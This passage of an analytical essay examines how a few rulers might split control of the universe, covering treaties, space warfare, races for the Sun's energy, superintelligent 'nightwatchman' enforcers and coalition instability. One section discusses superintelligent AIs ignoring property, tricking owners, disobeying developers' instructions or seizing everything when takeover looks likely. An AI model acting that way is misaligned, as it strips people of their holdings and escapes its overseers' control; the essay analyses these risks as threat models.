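Rulers could also merge their functions until each would lose more by separating than they could win. European states merged their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war less likely. But a temporary loss would not be enough to deter a patient linear ruler. A ruler who lost all production for a century while rebuilding what they used to share would lose only a hundred-millionth of ten billion years' output. Merging might work better if the rulers shared the AI systems that ran their weapons, but they would then face the same problems as with a joint enforcer.

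Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold but is "more hopeful than not", partly because rulers could use several of these methods at once. A deal can be worth signing even if it might be broken. In Forethought's example, two logarithmic powers have even odds of winning a fight. Each would prefer an even split to fighting, even with a 46% chance that the other would break the deal and leave them with 1 unit out of 10,000. Two linear powers would accept no risk of betrayal if fighting destroyed nothing, and at most a 20% risk if it destroyed a fifth of the total.

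### Is it easier to attack or defend a galaxy?

Once the rulers' probes have settled different galaxies, conquest may consume more resources than it captures. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between two roughly equal civilisations, each able to use the energy of a whole galaxy. Their galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, like the Milky Way and Andromeda.

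The attacker could combine lasers from many stars into one beam. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who presents Millidge's analysis, puts its power at 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could therefore hit a star or a planet, whose movements are predictable, but not a habitat that had been changing course at random.

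Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they give the defender time to react. At 90% of light speed, a projectile would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99.9%, the warning would be only 2,500 years. The defender could make the projectile miss by pushing it slightly with a laser, which takes far less energy than launching it did.

Invasion ships are even less promising. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), notes that they have to carry fuel to slow down. While they slowed, their exhaust would point at the defenders and be visible for thousands of years.

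If this is right, even a linear ruler would leave a well-defended neighbour alone. Wiblin notes that an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with fewer if it invaded other galaxies. A ruler who cared only about rank would attack only if doing so would destroy a larger fraction of the victim's holdings than of the ruler's own. Millidge makes an exception for attackers who hate the other side enough to accept a loss.

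The safest defence is to pull the hydrogen out of stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats, but this is less efficient than building around the stars. The loss wouldn't matter to a saturating ruler, but a linear ruler would lose utility in proportion to the wasted energy.

Millidge, who is not a physicist, warns that specific points could be wrong. The conclusion also applies only to mature, well-prepared civilisations, and a young one could be highly vulnerable to a first strike. A few rulers who had just divided the universe would all be in that position. They would live in one solar system, where light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so distance would not protect them. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current technology favours attackers in space, partly because of advances in weapons and in tracking other countries' spacecraft.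 A treaty might therefore be most fragile in its first decades and need much less enforcement a million years later.

### Would control of the Sun decide everything?

The Sun is probably the most important early prize. A ruler who controlled its output could launch probes first, stop others from launching theirs, and power weapons that no one on Earth could match.

Because a swarm of mirrors helps to build more mirrors, a short head start could give one ruler almost all of them. Suppose each ruler's swarm doubles every year, and one ruler starts five years before the other. When there is no room for more mirrors, the leader has 32 times as many as the rival, or 97% of the total. The leader could also put mirrors closer to the Sun and shade the rival's. The early stages might look like ordinary asteroid mining, so others might not notice until the swarm had doubled several times.

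But a rival with the same technology would have little reason to wait five years, and rulers who watched each other closely would probably start at almost the same time. A young swarm would also be easy to attack, since its mirrors would follow predictable orbits. Someone with much better AI might win on Earth before anyone had built a swarm at all. Early control of the Sun would therefore be decisive only if a ruler could get far enough ahead without provoking an attack. A treaty that divided the galaxies but left the Sun's energy to whoever collected it first would give every linear ruler a reason to race.

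### Enforcing a deal across galaxies

Distance makes conquest difficult, but also makes promises hard to check. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to fill some of his computers with the purest possible happiness, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running happiness may look the same as computers running copies of Earl. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he would keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before finding out that Andy was cheating.

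Retaliation would take millions more years. A ruler who discounted the future by 1% a year would ignore the threat of it, but one who cared equally about the next ten billion years might still take it seriously. Nearby galaxies might also prefer to stay out of the conflict. The expansion of space will eventually separate the galaxy groups for good. After that, no one could attack another group, but no one could punish a broken promise either, so a partner might stop cooperating as the separation approached.

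The essay proposes enforcing the rules locally. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that kept overwhelming power in the colony it founded. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, stop anyone from seizing other people's territory, and enforce contracts when people asked it to. It would also prevent wasteful racing, astronomical suffering and experiments that might destroy the universe. The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project.

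The rulers would have to agree on the nightwatchman's rules before the first probe left, and mistakes in those rules could become permanent. The nightwatchman would also need to watch every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless the nightwatchman could be guaranteed to enforce only a narrow set of rules.

A flaw in the design would affect every colony at once. The rulers could reduce this risk by using many designs, but that would raise the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1% with a single design and 63% with a hundred independent designs. If a flaw ruins only the colonies that have it, the average loss is 1% either way. A linear ruler would then be indifferent, and a risk-averse ruler would prefer many designs. If one rogue colony could destroy all the others, a single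 design would be safer for everyone.

### Would an AI respect anyone's galaxies?

All these arrangements depend on the rulers keeping control of their AI systems. Critics of the idea that people will one day own galaxies object that property has always depended on force. The Spanish were able to take the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligent AI could ignore government records of who owns what, or trick the owners into signing everything away. Several such AIs might respect one another's property but not humans'. Even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

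One reply is that an AI might follow its developers' written instructions, as a good employee does. Those instructions would probably require it to obey the law, and the officials and executives who influence the instructions would mostly be rich people who benefit from existing property rights. Someone who wanted to replace the instructions with their own orders would need many people's help. Critics answer that current AI systems don't follow their instructions reliably, and that a determined chief executive could fill the key positions with loyalists.

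Another reply is that a small group controlling an AI would need some way to divide what the AI produced. Existing shares could be an obvious starting point, even if nobody could enforce them in court. But the group might just as easily divide everything equally among its members and leave nothing for anyone else.

A more ambitious answer is to give AIs property of their own. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that relied on the property system would not rob or kill humans, because this would undermine a system extremely valuable to them. They might also worry that the same would happen to them next. This argument is most convincing if there are many AIs of similar strength. A single AI with linear preferences and a 90% chance of taking everything would abandon the system unless it already owned most of the resources or expected a takeover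 to destroy a large part of them.

Among a few rulers, legal title matters less than who controls the AIs. If the AIs obey the rulers, a title is a promise among the rulers, only as strong as their means of enforcing it. If the AIs don't obey, the division depends on what the AIs want, and the shape of the rulers' preferences no longer matters.

### Do insatiable wants make a small group unstable?

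There is a simple argument that a small group of insatiable rulers can't last. Rulers who always want more remain rivals however rich they become. The balance of power keeps changing, so sooner or later one of them will have a good chance of taking everything. Since no promise can bind that ruler, the group will break apart.

The claim about rivalry is strongest for rulers whose utility is linear or nearly linear in resources, because they would attack with only a modest advantage. Rulers with logarithmic utility also always want more, but they would wait until they were almost sure to win.

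In groups of three or more, linear rulers also have to worry about coalitions. Suppose three of them, A, B and C, each hold a third of R, and any two can defeat the third without losses. A and B can take C's share and have half each. C can then offer A 60% to switch sides, after which B can offer C half, and so on without end, because some pair can always do better than under the current division. Saturating rulers have no reason to start this cycle, since a third of R already gives each of them practically everything they want. For a logarithmic ruler, going from a third to half adds only about 2% to utility.

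The balance of power can shift whatever the rulers' preferences, but linear rulers have the strongest reason to shift it. Whether rulers can make binding promises depends mainly on technology, though their preferences determine how strong those promises must be. A linear ruler might keep a treaty for billions of years if breaking it would destroy enough resources, or if distance made conquest wasteful.

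Satiable rulers can also start a war, out of fear of being attacked. Suppose two rulers each hold half of R, war destroys nothing, and whoever strikes first is more likely to win everything. The table gives the smallest chance of being attacked that would make a ruler strike first.

| First striker's chance of winning | Saturating ruler | Logarithmic ruler | Linear ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 65% | strikes anyway |
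| 75% | 33% | 30% | strikes anyway |
| 90% | 11% | 8% | strikes anyway |
| 99% | 1% | strikes anyway | strikes anyway |

If striking first almost guarantees victory, a slight suspicion is enough to make two saturating rulers fight over galaxies that neither has any use for. Better inspections and defences would therefore help them as much as they would help linear rulers.

The group's preferences can also change after the treaty. Suppose that each of five saturating rulers has a 1% chance per century of developing linear preferences or handing power to someone who has them. After 10,000 years, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them has done so. The others could satisfy the linear ruler by giving up nearly all of R. If one of them kept only 20 k, the linear ruler would accept at most a one in 50 million chance of losing everything to take it. A very unequal division could therefore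 be more stable than an equal one, as long as the smaller side could make an attack even slightly dangerous.

Even if a group of linear rulers broke apart, people outside it might not regain any power. One of the rulers could defeat the rest and then rule alone, with no rivals and no need for outside support.
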